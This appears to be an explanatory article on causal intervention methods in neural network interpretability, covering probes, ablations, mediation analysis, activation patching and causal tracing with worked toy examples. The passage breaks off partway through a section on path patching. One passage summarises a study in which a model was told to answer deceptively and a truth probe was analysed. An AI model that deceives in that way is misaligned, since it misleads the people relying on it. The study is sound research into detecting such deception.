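# Causal intervention methods in neural network interpretability: how they work and where they assume a concept is located

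## Why researchers change a network's internal state instead of only reading it

Researchers use causal intervention methods to find out what the internal parts of a neural network do. They run the network on an input, overwrite some of the numbers it computes along the way, let the rest of the computation continue from there, and compare the new output with the original. If the output changes, the overwritten numbers mattered to it. These methods belong to interpretability, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs, and most of the work concerns language models, the networks behind systems such as ChatGPT and Claude.

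Researchers began by reading networks' internal states. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how, between 2016 and 2019, they found that a wide range of information could be recovered from a network's internal numbers, from syntactic categories to sentence length. In *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) date the first causal experiments of the current kind to 2017 and 2018 and their wider adoption to 2020. They suspect that doubts about what the earlier findings proved contributed to the change. To intervene, researchers also have to choose which numbers to overwrite, and that choice involves an assumption about where in the network a concept is located, which reading can leave vague.

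### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Its activations at a given internal point are the numbers it computes there while processing one input. A neuron is one coordinate of an activation vector, in the network's own basis.

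Each token position has a running vector, the residual stream, which each layer adds to rather than replaces. The stream after layer i equals the stream after layer i − 1 plus the outputs of layer i's attention block and multilayer perceptron (MLP) (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*). The stream at any depth is therefore the original token vector plus everything that earlier components have added, so researchers can separate the contributions one at a time. After the last layer, the network converts the stream into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the logits determine the probabilities of the next token.

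Information moves between positions only through attention heads, several of which work in parallel in each layer. A head compares a query vector from the current position with key vectors from that position and the earlier ones, and converts the matches into weights that sum to one. It then adds the weighted sum of those positions' "value" vectors to the current position's stream. Given the prompt "The capital of France is", some head must bring information about France to the position of "is", because the prediction comes from there. The MLP works on one position at a time. It multiplies the stream by a matrix to get a much longer vector, applies a nonlinear function to each entry separately (the simplest such function sets negative entries to zero), and multiplies the result by another matrix to return it to the stream's length. "MLP neurons" usually means the entries of the longer vector.

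So researchers must choose where to intervene. This location, called a site, consists of a layer, a token position, and either a whole component or part of its activation.

### One neuron or a direction across many

*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) reports that neuroscience has largely adopted the idea of distributed representation, in which a concept corresponds to a pattern across many neurons and each neuron takes part in many patterns. This replaced the simpler idea that each concept has its own neuron, such as a "grandmother cell" that would fire only at the thought of one's grandmother. In the study of artificial networks, the distributed view goes back at least to work by Smolensky, Rumelhart and McClelland in 1986.

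The simplest distributed pattern is a direction, which is a list of weights, one per neuron. Multiplying each neuron's value by its weight and adding the products gives the activation's projection on the direction (if the weights are scaled to unit length), a single number that measures how strongly the activation expresses the concept. A single neuron is the special case where all the other weights are zero. Some concepts seem to need more than one number. Mueller and colleagues give the example of the days of the week, which language models can arrange in a circle within a two-dimensional subspace.

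The superposition hypothesis proposes that a network's concepts don't line up with its neurons because the network represents more concepts than it has neurons. A space of d dimensions has only d mutually perpendicular directions but far more that are nearly perpendicular, so a network can fit in the extra concepts, with some interference between them. The hypothesis predicts neurons that respond to several unrelated concepts. Researchers find many of these, but Barez and colleagues caution that such neurons can arise without superposition and that the hypothesis remains unproven for large language models.

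The other reason is that the architecture doesn't single out the neuron axes in the residual stream. If the coordinates are rotated and the surrounding matrices are adjusted to match, the computation stays the same, apart from some details of normalisation. The axes do matter inside the MLP, because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately.

Arora and colleagues looked for the parts of Llama 3.1 8B that make a verb agree with its subject ("the parents are", "the parent is"). They ranked MLP neurons by estimated importance, kept the top ones, and set all the others to their average values. About 200 neurons, counting a neuron once for each token position, were enough to reproduce the behaviour almost perfectly. A sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, gave an equally compact result. In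 an earlier comparison with a cruder ranking method, the MLP's output, a shorter vector added to the residual stream, had required about a hundred times as many units as the neurons inside the MLP. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) points to similar evidence for a newer model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The behaviour therefore involves many neurons but only a small fraction of the network's, and the number of units needed evidently depends on which vector one examines.

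### A network with two neurons

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, use a network small enough to check by hand. It takes two inputs, x1 and x2, each 0 (false) or 1 (true), and its task is to answer True when both are true. It has two neurons and one output:

H1 = 0.940 x1 − 0.342 x2

H2 = 0.342 x1 + 0.940 x2

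O = H1 + H2 − 1.8

The answer is True when O is greater than 0.

| Input (x1 x2) | H1 | H2 | H1 − H2 | H1 + H2 | O | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.80 | False |
| 10 | 0.94 | 0.34 | 0.60 | 1.28 | −0.52 | False |
| 01 | −0.34 | 0.94 | −1.28 | 0.60 | −1.20 | False |
| 11 | 0.60 | 1.28 | −0.68 | 1.88 | 0.08 | True |

The weights 0.940 and 0.342 are the cosine and sine of 20 degrees, so the hidden layer holds the two inputs rotated by that angle. Neither neuron equals either input. H1 mostly follows x1 but is 0.34 lower when x2 is true. The combination −0.342 H1 + 0.940 H2 equals x2 exactly for all four input pairs, so the hidden layer encodes x2 along a direction that combines both neurons.

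### Information that is present and information that is used

A probe is a classifier that researchers train to predict a property of the input from a network's activations, without changing them. The common kind, a linear probe, projects the activations onto a direction and compares the result with a threshold. Suppose a researcher uses a linear probe on the difference H1 − H2 to test whether the two-neuron network represents x2. A threshold of −0.3 classifies every input correctly, because the difference is 0 or 0.60 when x2 is false and −1.28 or −0.68 when x2 is true.

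But O depends on the neurons only through their sum. Setting both neurons to their average removes the difference between them and leaves the sum unchanged. On input 11, the neurons go from 0.60 and 1.28 to 0.94 each, and O is still 0.08. The same holds for the other three inputs. The probe has found information in the activations that the network does not use.

A failed probe also doesn't prove that the network ignores a variable. This network uses x2, since input 10 gives False and input 11 gives True. The variable affects the output by adding 0.60 to the sum, but a linear probe can't reliably recover x2 from that sum. In increasing order, the sums are 0, 0.60, 1.28 and 1.88, and the matching values of x2 are 0, 1, 0 and 1, so no single threshold gets more than three of the four right.

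Much of the early worry about probes was that a flexible classifier might succeed by fitting noise or some correlated property. In 2019 Hewitt and Liang proposed a check called the control task, which trains the same kind of probe on random labels and measures how much better it does on the real ones. This is useful, but it cannot show that the coordinate in the two-neuron network is idle, because the information there is real. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. A good enough instrument might recover the word from the ripples, but nobody would infer that the pond uses the word.

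Large models show the same gap. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, told Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer true-or-false questions deceptively, and used a sparse autoencoder to break a published truth probe down into features. They ranked the features by how closely they line up with the probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's answer is to them. The two top-100 lists shared 12 features. Subtracting features that ranked high on both lists flipped between 13% and 27% of the answers, depending on how many were subtracted. Features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and random ones 1%. When the team ranked features on half of the statements and tested on the other half, features high on both lists flipped 12% and probe-only features flipped 8.5%, so some of the probe-only features probably have a small effect on the answers.

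Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, studied Pythia, a model family with public training checkpoints, at six sizes and eight points in training. A linear probe recovered the target variable almost perfectly from the earliest checkpoint on. But adding the probe's direction to the activations had no more effect than adding a random direction of equal length in 43 of the 48 combinations of size and checkpoint, and in four early ones it pushed the answer the wrong way. Xun only tested adding the probe's own direction at a single site, so another direction might have worked. How strongly the directions found by linear methods affect the output also varies by model. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports that linear methods recover the relation between a concept and its parent category in all four models tested, but that the directions they find often control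 Qwen3 14B's word predictions only weakly, and have clearly more control over Llama 3.1 8B's.

### Removing a part and inserting a value

Reading a network's internal state cannot settle what the network uses, so researchers run two kinds of experiment. To test whether the output needs a particular part, they remove that part's contribution (an ablation) by setting it to zero, to an average or to its value on another input, and see whether the behaviour disappears. To test whether changing the part is enough to change the output, they insert its value from a different input and see whether the output changes accordingly. Barez and colleagues describe these as tests of necessity and sufficiency. They correspond to the two halves of David Lewis's 1973 account of causation, which Mueller and colleagues use as their starting point. In that account, an event E depends on C if E would have happened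 had C happened, and would not have happened had C not happened.

Removing H1 on input 11 by setting it to zero gives O = 1.28 − 1.80 = −0.52, which changes the answer from True to False, so the True answer depends on H1. On the other three inputs, the answer stays False when H1 is removed. Someone who tested only those inputs would have seen no effect on the answer and might have concluded that H1 was irrelevant.

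In their insertion example, Geiger and colleagues run input 01 and raise H1 from −0.34 to 1.34, which changes O to 0.48 and flips the answer to True. No input produces an H1 of 1.34, but 0.94, the value H1 has on input 10, also flips the answer, with O at 0.08. On input 00, however, setting H1 to 0.94 gives an O of −0.86, and the answer is still False. "Sufficient" in this literature usually means sufficient given the rest of the run. A stricter sense requires the behaviour to occur with only the chosen part active, and H1 fails that test.

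Researchers can't learn from either test what a part represents. The True answer depends on H1, for example, but H1 is a mixture of both inputs. Null results also need care, because a part can contribute to the output even if removing it changes little. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) reports that when an attention layer in a 7-billion-parameter language model was ablated, a later layer sometimes increased its contribution and made up for much of the loss. The null result for H1 − H2 is conclusive only because the whole network fits into three equations, so we can check that it has no backup.

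### Why the comparison can be exact

Nobody can observe the same patient both taking a drug and not taking it, which statisticians call the fundamental problem of causal inference. A randomised trial, as *A Primer on Deep Learning for Causal Inference* (2021) describes it, assigns each unit, here a patient, to treatment or control by chance and then measures the outcome. Comparing the two groups gives an average effect, but the effect on any one patient remains unknown.

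A researcher can observe a network's output both with and without a change to its internal state. They run the same weights on the same input twice and change one activation the second time. The difference between the outputs is the effect of that change on that input. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) explains that this works because there is no extra randomness inside the network, so the input and the intervention together determine every activation and the output. (A chatbot's replies vary because the software draws each token at random from the probabilities the network has already computed.) The researcher also doesn't have to guess at the causal structure, because, as McGrath and colleagues point out, a network's computational graph is already its causal graph. To intervene, the researcher replaces the formula for one quantity with a constant and computes everything downstream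 with the original formulas.

*On the Relationship Between Explanation and Prediction* (2022) studies how training settings affect a network's predictions. Each alternative setting requires a new training run, so most alternatives go unobserved. Overwriting an activation, by contrast, takes only one more pass through an existing network.

The result of an intervention is exact only for one input and one change at a time. A claim about how a model behaves in general still depends on a sample of inputs, with the usual sampling error. It also depends on the values the researcher chose to put in. For example, setting H1 to 1.34 gives an exact answer about a state that none of the network's four inputs can produce.

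## Measuring how much of an effect passes through a neuron or attention head

Overwriting an activation shows whether the output depends on it. When a change in the input changes the output, causal mediation analysis, a method from statistics, measures how much of that effect passes through a chosen part of the network. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues applied it to the neurons and attention heads of language models in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020). Mueller and colleagues credit this work with making causal methods popular in interpretability.

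### The drug, the headache and the aspirin

*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first published in 2001) describes a drug that can cause headaches. Patients with headaches tend to take aspirin, which may affect the disease itself or change how well the drug works. So the drug can act on the disease directly or through the aspirin, which is a mediator.

Let Y be the patient's outcome and M the amount of aspirin. Write 1 for treatment and 0 for no treatment, so that M(1) is the aspirin the patient takes when treated and M(0) the aspirin they take when untreated. Pearl's three effects, for one patient, are:

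Total effect = Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0))

Natural direct effect = Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0))

Natural indirect effect = Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0))

For the direct effect, the patient gets the drug but only as much aspirin as they would take without the drug. A manufacturer would want to know the direct effect before removing the side effect. For the indirect effect, the patient doesn't get the drug but takes as much aspirin as they would have taken with it. "Natural" means that the amount of aspirin is what this patient would have chosen, rather than a dose fixed for everyone.

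The direct and indirect effects always add up to the total effect in a linear system, but not in general. Pearl imagines a patient who takes aspirin only when given a drug, and the drug helps only in combination with aspirin. The direct effect is zero because the drug does nothing without aspirin. If aspirin alone does nothing either, the indirect effect is also zero, even though the treatment works.

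In a network, a researcher can measure Y(0, M(1)) by recording the mediator's value in one run and inserting it into another. Doctors can't measure Y(0, M(1)) in a patient, because they can only learn M(1) by treating the patient.

### "The nurse said that"

Vig and colleagues studied gender bias in the language model GPT-2. They gave it prompts such as "The nurse said that" and compared the probabilities of "he" and "she" as the next word. Their measure, y, is the probability of the pronoun that goes against the stereotype divided by the probability of the pronoun that fits it. For this prompt, "he" had a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, so y = 3.1/22.4 = 0.14. They then replaced "nurse" with "man", which raised "he" to 31.5% and lowered "she" to 2.4%, so y = 31.5/2.4 = 13.1.

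Because y varies so much between sentences, they measured relative changes instead of differences. The total effect is 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. The direct and indirect effects use the same formula, with a different run in place of the 13.1:

| Effect | Prompt the network runs on | Where the neuron's value comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Total | "The man said that" | the same run |
| Natural direct | "The man said that" | the run on "The nurse said that" |
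| Natural indirect | "The nurse said that" | the run on "The man said that" |

To find one neuron's indirect effect, they ran the "man" prompt and recorded the neuron's value at the word "man". They then ran the "nurse" prompt, set the same neuron at the word "nurse" to the recorded value, and let the network compute the rest as usual. If this raised y from 0.14 to, say, 0.21, the neuron's indirect effect would be 0.21/0.14 − 1 = 0.5. They averaged this effect over all the sentences.

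The total effect reflects the model's knowledge of word gender as well as any bias. A model with no stereotype about nurses would have y = 1 for the nurse prompt, but it would still prefer "he" after "The man said that". If y were 13.1 for that prompt, the total effect would be 12.1. A neuron with a large indirect effect may therefore carry the information that a man is male, rather than anything about nurses.

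### What the study found

The neuron experiments used five sizes of GPT-2, from 82 million to 1.56 billion parameters, and 2,873 prompts made by combining 17 sentence templates with 169 professions. For attention heads, Vig and colleagues used Winobias and Winogender, two sets of sentences that test whether a system links pronouns to stereotypical jobs. One prompt is "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", with "was caring" and "was screaming" as the two continuations. The change to the input replaced "she" with "he". The mediator was a head's attention weights, which are how much it attends to each earlier word, rather than the content it copies.

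On the professions, the trained GPT-2 small had an average total effect of 112.3, compared with 0.12 for the same network with random weights, so the bias comes from training, not the architecture. The contrast is weaker on Winobias, at 0.25 compared with 0.07. The researchers calculated the 0.25 after removing the examples with a negative total effect and the weakest quarter of the positive ones. Without this filter, the average is 0.115.

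Attention effects were concentrated in a few heads. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, and changing 10 of them had as much effect as changing all 144. The first six that the search picked were in layers 4 and 5, in the middle of the network. Many of the other 134 heads reduce the effect and can cancel out others that add to it, so this result doesn't mean that they do nothing. On an example sentence, one of the three strongest heads attended to the stereotypical candidate, another to the words just after it, and the third to the other candidate.

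Changing about 4% of the neurons was enough to match the effect of changing all of them. More than half of these were in the embedding (the vector for each word before the first layer) and the first layer. The method partly guarantees this result, because replacing the whole embedding of "nurse" with that of "man" is the same as changing the word, so the entire effect has to pass through the embedding. In later layers, attention heads may already have copied the information to other positions, where an intervention at the word "nurse" can't reach it. In five other transformer models, including BERT, the effect didn't drop as sharply after the embedding.

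Vig and colleagues also compared the sum of the separate indirect effects with the effect of changing all the heads or neurons at once. For attention heads, the two differed by 0.7% to 11.3%, depending on the model. For neurons in GPT-2 small, the separate effects summed to 4.0, while the joint effect was 112.3. They conclude that heads work mostly independently and that neurons amplify one another. They report that their findings hold with other measures of bias, but some of the gap between 4.0 and 112.3 comes from using a ratio. If ten neurons each independently double y, each has an indirect effect of 1 and the sum is 10, but together they multiply y by 1,024, for a joint effect of 1,023. The effects of heads were far smaller, and for small effects, multiplying and adding give similar results.

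For attention heads, the direct and indirect effects also came close to adding up to the total effect. This isn't guaranteed in a nonlinear network and happens only when the change of input and the mediator barely interact. In every model size except the smallest, more of the total effect passed through the heads than around them.

### Dividing an effect between two neurons

In the two-neuron network, O = H1 + H2 − 1.8. Changing the input from 01 to 11 switches on x1 and raises O from −1.20 to 0.08, a total effect of 1.28 (measured here as a plain difference). To get H1's indirect effect, we run the network on 01 but set H1 to 0.60, its value on 11. O rises to −0.26, so 0.94 of the effect passes through H1. Setting only H2 to its value on 11, which is 1.28, raises O to −0.86, so 0.34 passes through H2. The two parts add up exactly to the total effect because the network is linear up to O.

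Neither change flips the answer to True, because O stays below 0 both times. A researcher who recorded only the answers would find a total effect but no indirect effect through either neuron. This is a good reason to measure scores or probabilities.

Now switch on x2 instead, by changing the input from 10 to 11. O rises by 0.60, with 0.94 passing through H2 and −0.34 through H1. Each neuron therefore mediates both inputs. The figures are correct, but they don't reveal that the network represents the first input as one thing. The combination 0.940 H1 + 0.342 H2 equals x1 on every input, and switching on x1 moves the activation along exactly this direction. If we took the direction as the mediator, the full 1.28 would pass through it. Mediation analysis permits that choice, but going through the neurons one by one doesn't tell a researcher which direction to try. (Geiger and colleagues treat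 mediation analysis as a special case of a broader framework, causal abstraction, whose methods can search for such directions.)

### Subject and verb

Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, applied the same analysis to subject-verb agreement, which has a correct answer to compare with, unlike gender bias. They changed the subject from singular to plural or the reverse ("author" to "authors") and divided the probability of the verb form that was wrong for the original subject by the probability of the form that was right for it. They used six sentence structures with 300 prompts each. In some, the verb directly follows the subject, and in others, adverbs or a phrase such as "behind the cars" come between them.

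Where subject and verb were adjacent, GPT-2's total effects were between 1,000 and 5,000. The total effect is the product of two ratios, minus 1, so it can be large even when each ratio is moderate. Each ratio is the probability of the right verb form divided by that of the wrong one, with one ratio for the singular sentence and one for the plural. A model that gives the right form 50 times the probability of the wrong one in both sentences has a total effect of 2,499. Larger models didn't consistently have larger effects.

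The researchers then looked at the 5% of neurons with the largest indirect effects in each layer. When the subject and verb were adjacent, the effects grew steadily towards the top of GPT-2. When one or more words separated them, the effects peaked in the embedding and again in the upper-middle layers, then fell to zero at the top. Finlayson and colleagues see this as evidence of two separate mechanisms for agreement. But if they changed neurons at the subject, as Vig and colleagues did at the profession, some of the difference is unavoidable. When the verb comes right after the subject, the network predicts it from the subject's own position, so the top-layer neurons there directly affect the prediction. When other words come between, the network predicts the verb from a later position, which information in the top layer at the subject can't reach because no attention heads remain to carry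 it.

The top neurons overlapped between structures, and the overlap was greater for grammatically similar structures. In one upper layer of GPT-2 medium, the pattern of overlap closely resembled the researchers' own ranking of which structures are alike. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) reports that different types of agreement also share units in large language models.

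Finlayson and colleagues found no consistent effect for attention heads, but this result applies only to the intervention they used. If they changed only the attention weights, as Vig and colleagues did, they could have missed a head that attends to the subject in both sentences and copies "singular" from one and "plural" from the other.

Later work did find such heads. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, studied agreement in the Pythia models and intervened on whole heads, not only on their attention to the subject. Their measure of sufficiency amounts to the indirect effect divided by the total effect, using differences in log probability. A score of 100% means that inserting a part's value from the other sentence shifts the prediction as much as changing the subject does. They also replaced parts with their average values to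 check that the model needed them. In the fully trained Pythia-1B, 18 neurons and one attention head carry most of the agreement signal, and the information passes through a single dimension of that head's activation.

The location can also move while the behaviour stays much the same. Pythia-1B learned agreement within the first 2% of training, when it got 99.0% of sentence pairs right, compared with 94.8% at the end. Two attention heads carried the information early in training, and a third took over later. The number of neurons involved also shrank. Many of the important neurons stayed the same, but some came to act through the new head. So a map of where agreement happens in one checkpoint may be wrong for another, even if both get the grammar right.

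### Are there neurons for facts?

Agreement in English has only two values, singular and plural. Facts would be a harder test of the idea that single neurons hold concepts, since a model may well have stored more facts than it has neurons. In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) looked for neurons that express particular facts in BERT, a model that fills in blanks using the words on both sides. Their prompts left out the answer, as in "The capital of Ireland is ___".

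They gave each MLP neuron a score by raising it gradually from zero to its normal value v, and adding up how much each small step changed the probability P of the right answer. If only this neuron varies, the sum has a simple value:

score = ∫ P′(u) du from 0 to v = P(v) − P(0)

The score is the drop in probability from setting the neuron to zero, apart from a small error from computing it in 20 steps. This is an ablation effect, not an indirect effect in Pearl's sense, because it compares the neuron's value with zero rather than with its value for another country. A neuron can therefore get a high score for helping with capitals in general, even if it has nothing to do with Ireland.

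To filter out neurons that respond to wording or grammar, Dai and colleagues kept only those that scored highly across differently worded prompts for the same fact. This left an average of 4.13 neurons per fact, largely because they adjusted the threshold until the average for each relation fell between two and five. The overlap between facts is more informative. Pairs of facts about different relations, such as a capital and a birthplace, shared only 0.09 neurons on average, while pairs about the same relation shared 1.23.

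Setting a fact's neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 29.03% relative to its starting value. The score had selected neurons for roughly this effect, so doubling their activations was a more independent test, and it raised the probability by 31.17%. Dai and colleagues also tried to replace facts by editing the output weights of about four neurons. The model gave the intended new answer in 34.4% of cases, and never did when random neurons were edited. These results show that the neurons influence the answer, but Dai and colleagues made the stronger claim that they express facts stored in the MLP.

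Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, objected to that further step. They ran the same search on a point of grammar, the choice between "this" or "that" and "these" or "those", and found just two neurons in BERT, one for singular and one for plural. Setting the plural neuron to zero made plural words less likely, including words outside the search, such as "both" and "several". It also made "scattered" less likely, which isn't grammatically plural but tends to appear before plural nouns. Niu and colleagues conclude that the neuron tracks which words occur together, rather than a rule or a piece of knowledge.

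Setting the neurons to zero also rarely changed the model's choice between the right and wrong word, overturning at most 5.2% of choices. For facts, the paper cites an earlier evaluation in which edits to knowledge neurons succeeded between 1.66% and 47.86% of the time, depending on the model and dataset. It calls the idea that MLP neurons store facts "at best, an oversimplification". The low figures show that the rest of the network can usually determine the answer without these neurons. The neurons may still be important, since a strong preference for one word can survive a large fall in its probability.

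Later studies mostly support the critics. *Knowledge Localization* (2024) reports that many facts have no fixed set of knowledge neurons, and proposes that the neurons involved depend on the question. *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025) argues that such neurons have a limited effect because each fact is spread across many of them. It also finds that learned features, which can combine many neurons, are easier to interpret.

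Balogh (2026), in *Darkness Visible*, repeated the search in the last layer of GPT-2 small with 20 prompts about different facts. Eight neurons were among the 20 highest-scoring ones for at least 16 of the prompts, which is evidence against each fact having its own neurons. Setting the top 20 to zero raised the probability of the right answer by 8.0 percentage points on average. Balogh argues that these neurons adjust a prediction that attention has already brought in, and compares them to highway signs, which direct cars without storing the destinations. The increase is puzzling because, by Dai and colleagues' definition, setting a single high-scoring neuron to zero should lower the probability. It may come from removing 20 neurons at once, or from a difference in how Balogh ranked them. The experiment covers one layer of one small model, and Balogh leaves open whether the same is true of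 BERT.

Some individual neurons have a large effect. Arora and colleagues found small sets of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that encode a step of reasoning, such as going from a city to its state, and could change the model's answer by adjusting them. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. In each model, they replaced the values of one or two MLP neurons with those from a matching statement with the opposite answer. This shrank the models' margin in favour of the correct answer by 52.7% to 56.6%, and the researchers describe these neurons as carrying more than half of the total effect.

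That share is about half as large by Pearl's definition. Swapping every activation would turn the run on a true statement into the run on its false partner, so the margin would reverse, a fall of 200% rather than 100%. The neurons' indirect effect is therefore about 26% to 28% of the total. This is still large for one or two neurons out of hundreds of thousands, but most of the effect passes through other parts of the model. Ahmad and colleagues also found neurons that push the answer the opposite way.

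## Locating facts and circuits by copying activations between runs

Vig and colleagues copied activations from one run into another to measure how much of a known effect passed through a neuron or head. Since 2022, researchers have also used this operation, activation patching, as a search tool. They copy activations at every layer and token position in turn and map where the copy changes the answer. When they copy a whole component's output, they assume that the information is in that component at that position, but not that it sits in a particular neuron or direction. (They can also copy a single direction, but they have to find it first.)

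### The procedure

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". To find the parts that deal with the landmark, a researcher would:

1. Choose a second input that differs only in the landmark, such as "The Louvre is in". This is the source input, and the Colosseum prompt is the base input.
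2. Run the model on the source input and store its activations.
3. Run it on the base input, but overwrite the activation at one site with the stored value, and let the model compute the rest as usual.
4. Score the output, for example by the logit difference between "Paris" and "Rome".
5. Repeat for every layer and position.

A rescaled score makes different prompts comparable:

effect = (patched score − base score) / (source score − base score)

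A value of 0 means the patch did not change the output, and 1 means it changed the output as much as swapping the whole input. The value is Pearl's natural indirect effect as a share of the total effect.

The map covers only what differs between the two inputs. Using the Italian prompt "Il Colosseo è dentro" as the source would show where the model represents the prompt's language. Changing "in the city of" to "in the country of" would locate the parts that select which fact about the Colosseum to recall. Parts that work the same way on both inputs don't appear on the map, even if the model can't answer without them.

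### Restoring an answer and breaking it

Researchers usually call the input with the right answer "clean" and the other one "corrupted". They can copy activations in either direction. In denoising, they put a clean activation into the corrupted run and see whether the right answer returns. In noising, they put a corrupted activation into the clean run and see whether the right answer disappears.

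The two directions can give opposite results. In the two-neuron network, let input 11 be clean (True) and 00 corrupted (False). The middle column below uses the original formula, O = H1 + H2 − 1.8. The right-hand column replaces 1.8 with 0.5, so either neuron alone is enough for a True answer.

| Run | O with constant 1.8 | O with constant 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.08, True | 1.38, True |
| Corrupted | −1.80, False | −0.50, False |
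| Denoising H1 | −1.20, False | 0.10, True |
| Denoising H2 | −0.52, False | 0.78, True |
| Noising H1 | −0.52, False | 0.78, True |
| Noising H2 | −1.20, False | 0.10, True |

When the answer needs both neurons, noising finds both and denoising finds neither. The results are reversed when either neuron is enough. Heimersheim and Nanda expect the first pattern where one head depends on another, and the second where heads are redundant.

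Denoising can also bring back the right answer when the restored activation belongs to a late component that only passes on results computed earlier. Such a component has received input from everything before it, so its clean activation already contains those results.

### Causal tracing of facts

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) produced the best-known map of this kind in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They wanted to find where GPT-2 XL, a model with 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters, recalls facts such as which city the Space Needle is in. They took 1,000 prompts that the model completed correctly and corrupted each one by adding random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens (here "Space Needle"). The noise had three times the standard deviation of the model's token embeddings. They then restored clean activations one site at a time, a form of denoising they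 named causal tracing.

The average probability of the right answer was 27.0% in the clean runs and 8.5% in the corrupted ones. The noise therefore cost about 18.6 percentage points, and the restorations won back part of this:

| What they restored | Position | Layer with the largest effect | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One residual-stream vector | Subject's last token | 15 | 8.7 |
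| Ten consecutive MLP outputs | Subject's last token | Centred on 17 | 6.6 |
| Ten consecutive attention outputs | Subject's last token | (not the main site) | 1.6 |
| Ten consecutive attention outputs | Last token of the prompt | Centred on 32 | about 8.0 |

The surprising result was the early site at the subject's last token, the first position where the model has the whole name available. The effect at the end of the prompt is unsurprising because the model makes its prediction there.

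To check the role of the MLPs, Meng and colleagues restored a residual-stream vector at the subject but froze the later MLP outputs at that token in their corrupted state. Restoring the vector at the lowest layers now had no effect, while restoring it at higher layers worked nearly as well as before. Freezing attention instead produced no such change. So the clean information in the lowest layers helps only if the middle-layer MLPs can process it. They proposed that these MLPs take in the subject's name and output stored facts about the subject, which attention later copies to the end of the prompt.

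This pattern is an average, and individual cases differ. For Windows Media Player, the decisive token was "Windows", and for Mitsubishi Electric, the word "Electric" wasn't needed to recall the headquarters. The layer can vary even for a single fact. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the location of the Eiffel Tower with three wordings of the prompt and got layers 12, 16 and 20.

Later work has found the two sites in many other models, but the early one doesn't always depend on MLPs. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, a 2022 follow-up to causal tracing, found strong effects from the earliest attention layers in GPT-J, though further tests suggested that attention didn't do much to mediate the recall itself. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that the effects are concentrated in early MLPs in GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-3.2-1B, but in early attention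 layers in models based on Qwen. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found an early site that depended mainly on MLPs in all four models it tested, including some that don't generate text from left to right. One of the four, Qwen, also had a secondary contribution from early attention.

### How the corruption and the score change the map

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, repeated the GPT-2 XL experiment with 145 pairs of prompts. They replaced the subject with a similar one, such as the Eiffel Tower with the Colosseum, instead of adding noise. The peak in the middle MLP layers nearly vanished, whereas with noise it was two to five times as high. They suspect that noise puts the model into states that never occur in normal use, but they don't call the noise results illusory. In some arithmetic tasks,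 swapping tokens gave the sharper peak.

Restoring several layers together also exaggerates the peak. Meng and colleagues used windows of ten layers because restoring a single MLP layer had a negligible effect. Zhang and Nanda compared restoring a window jointly with restoring its layers one by one and adding up the effects. The joint peak was 1.4 to 1.75 times as high, depending on the window size, possibly because restoring a whole window stops corrupted information from re-entering between its layers. So the evidence supports a role for a range of middle layers working together, but is much weaker for any single layer.

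The choice of score affects the map too. With swapped subjects, the total effect at the subject's last token was 4.33 times the total for its middle tokens when Zhang and Nanda measured probability, but only 1.22 times when they measured the logit difference. Adding 2 to a token's logit multiplies its odds by about 7.4, which raises a probability of 1% to 7% but one of 30% to 76%. Measured by probability, the same contribution therefore looks much larger when other parts have already brought the model close to the answer.

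Both pairs of researchers prefer the logit difference. It ignores components that raise both candidate answers' scores equally, and the residual stream contributes to it almost additively. But in a corrupted run the model usually favours the wrong answer, so a patch that only damages the model can lower that answer's score and look like a partial recovery. Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking each answer's score separately.

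### Following a circuit from head to head

A map of important sites doesn't show how they work together. If patching a head changes the output, the head may act on the output directly or through a later head. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced path patching to separate these cases. The method replaces a head's output with its output on a second input, but the change reaches only one chosen receiver, such as the final logits or the query of a later head. The other heads between them keep their original values, and everything after the receiver runs as usual.

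They used it to study how GPT-2 small completes a sentence that begins "When Mary and John went to the store" and continues "John gave a drink to". The model preferred the right name, Mary, in 99.3% of such sentences, with an average logit difference of 3.56. Their second input was the same kind of sentence with three unrelated names. They first looked for heads that affect the logits directly, then for heads that affect those heads, and so on back towards the input. The resulting circuit, a set of components that together perform a task, has 26 of the model's 144 heads, in seven types:

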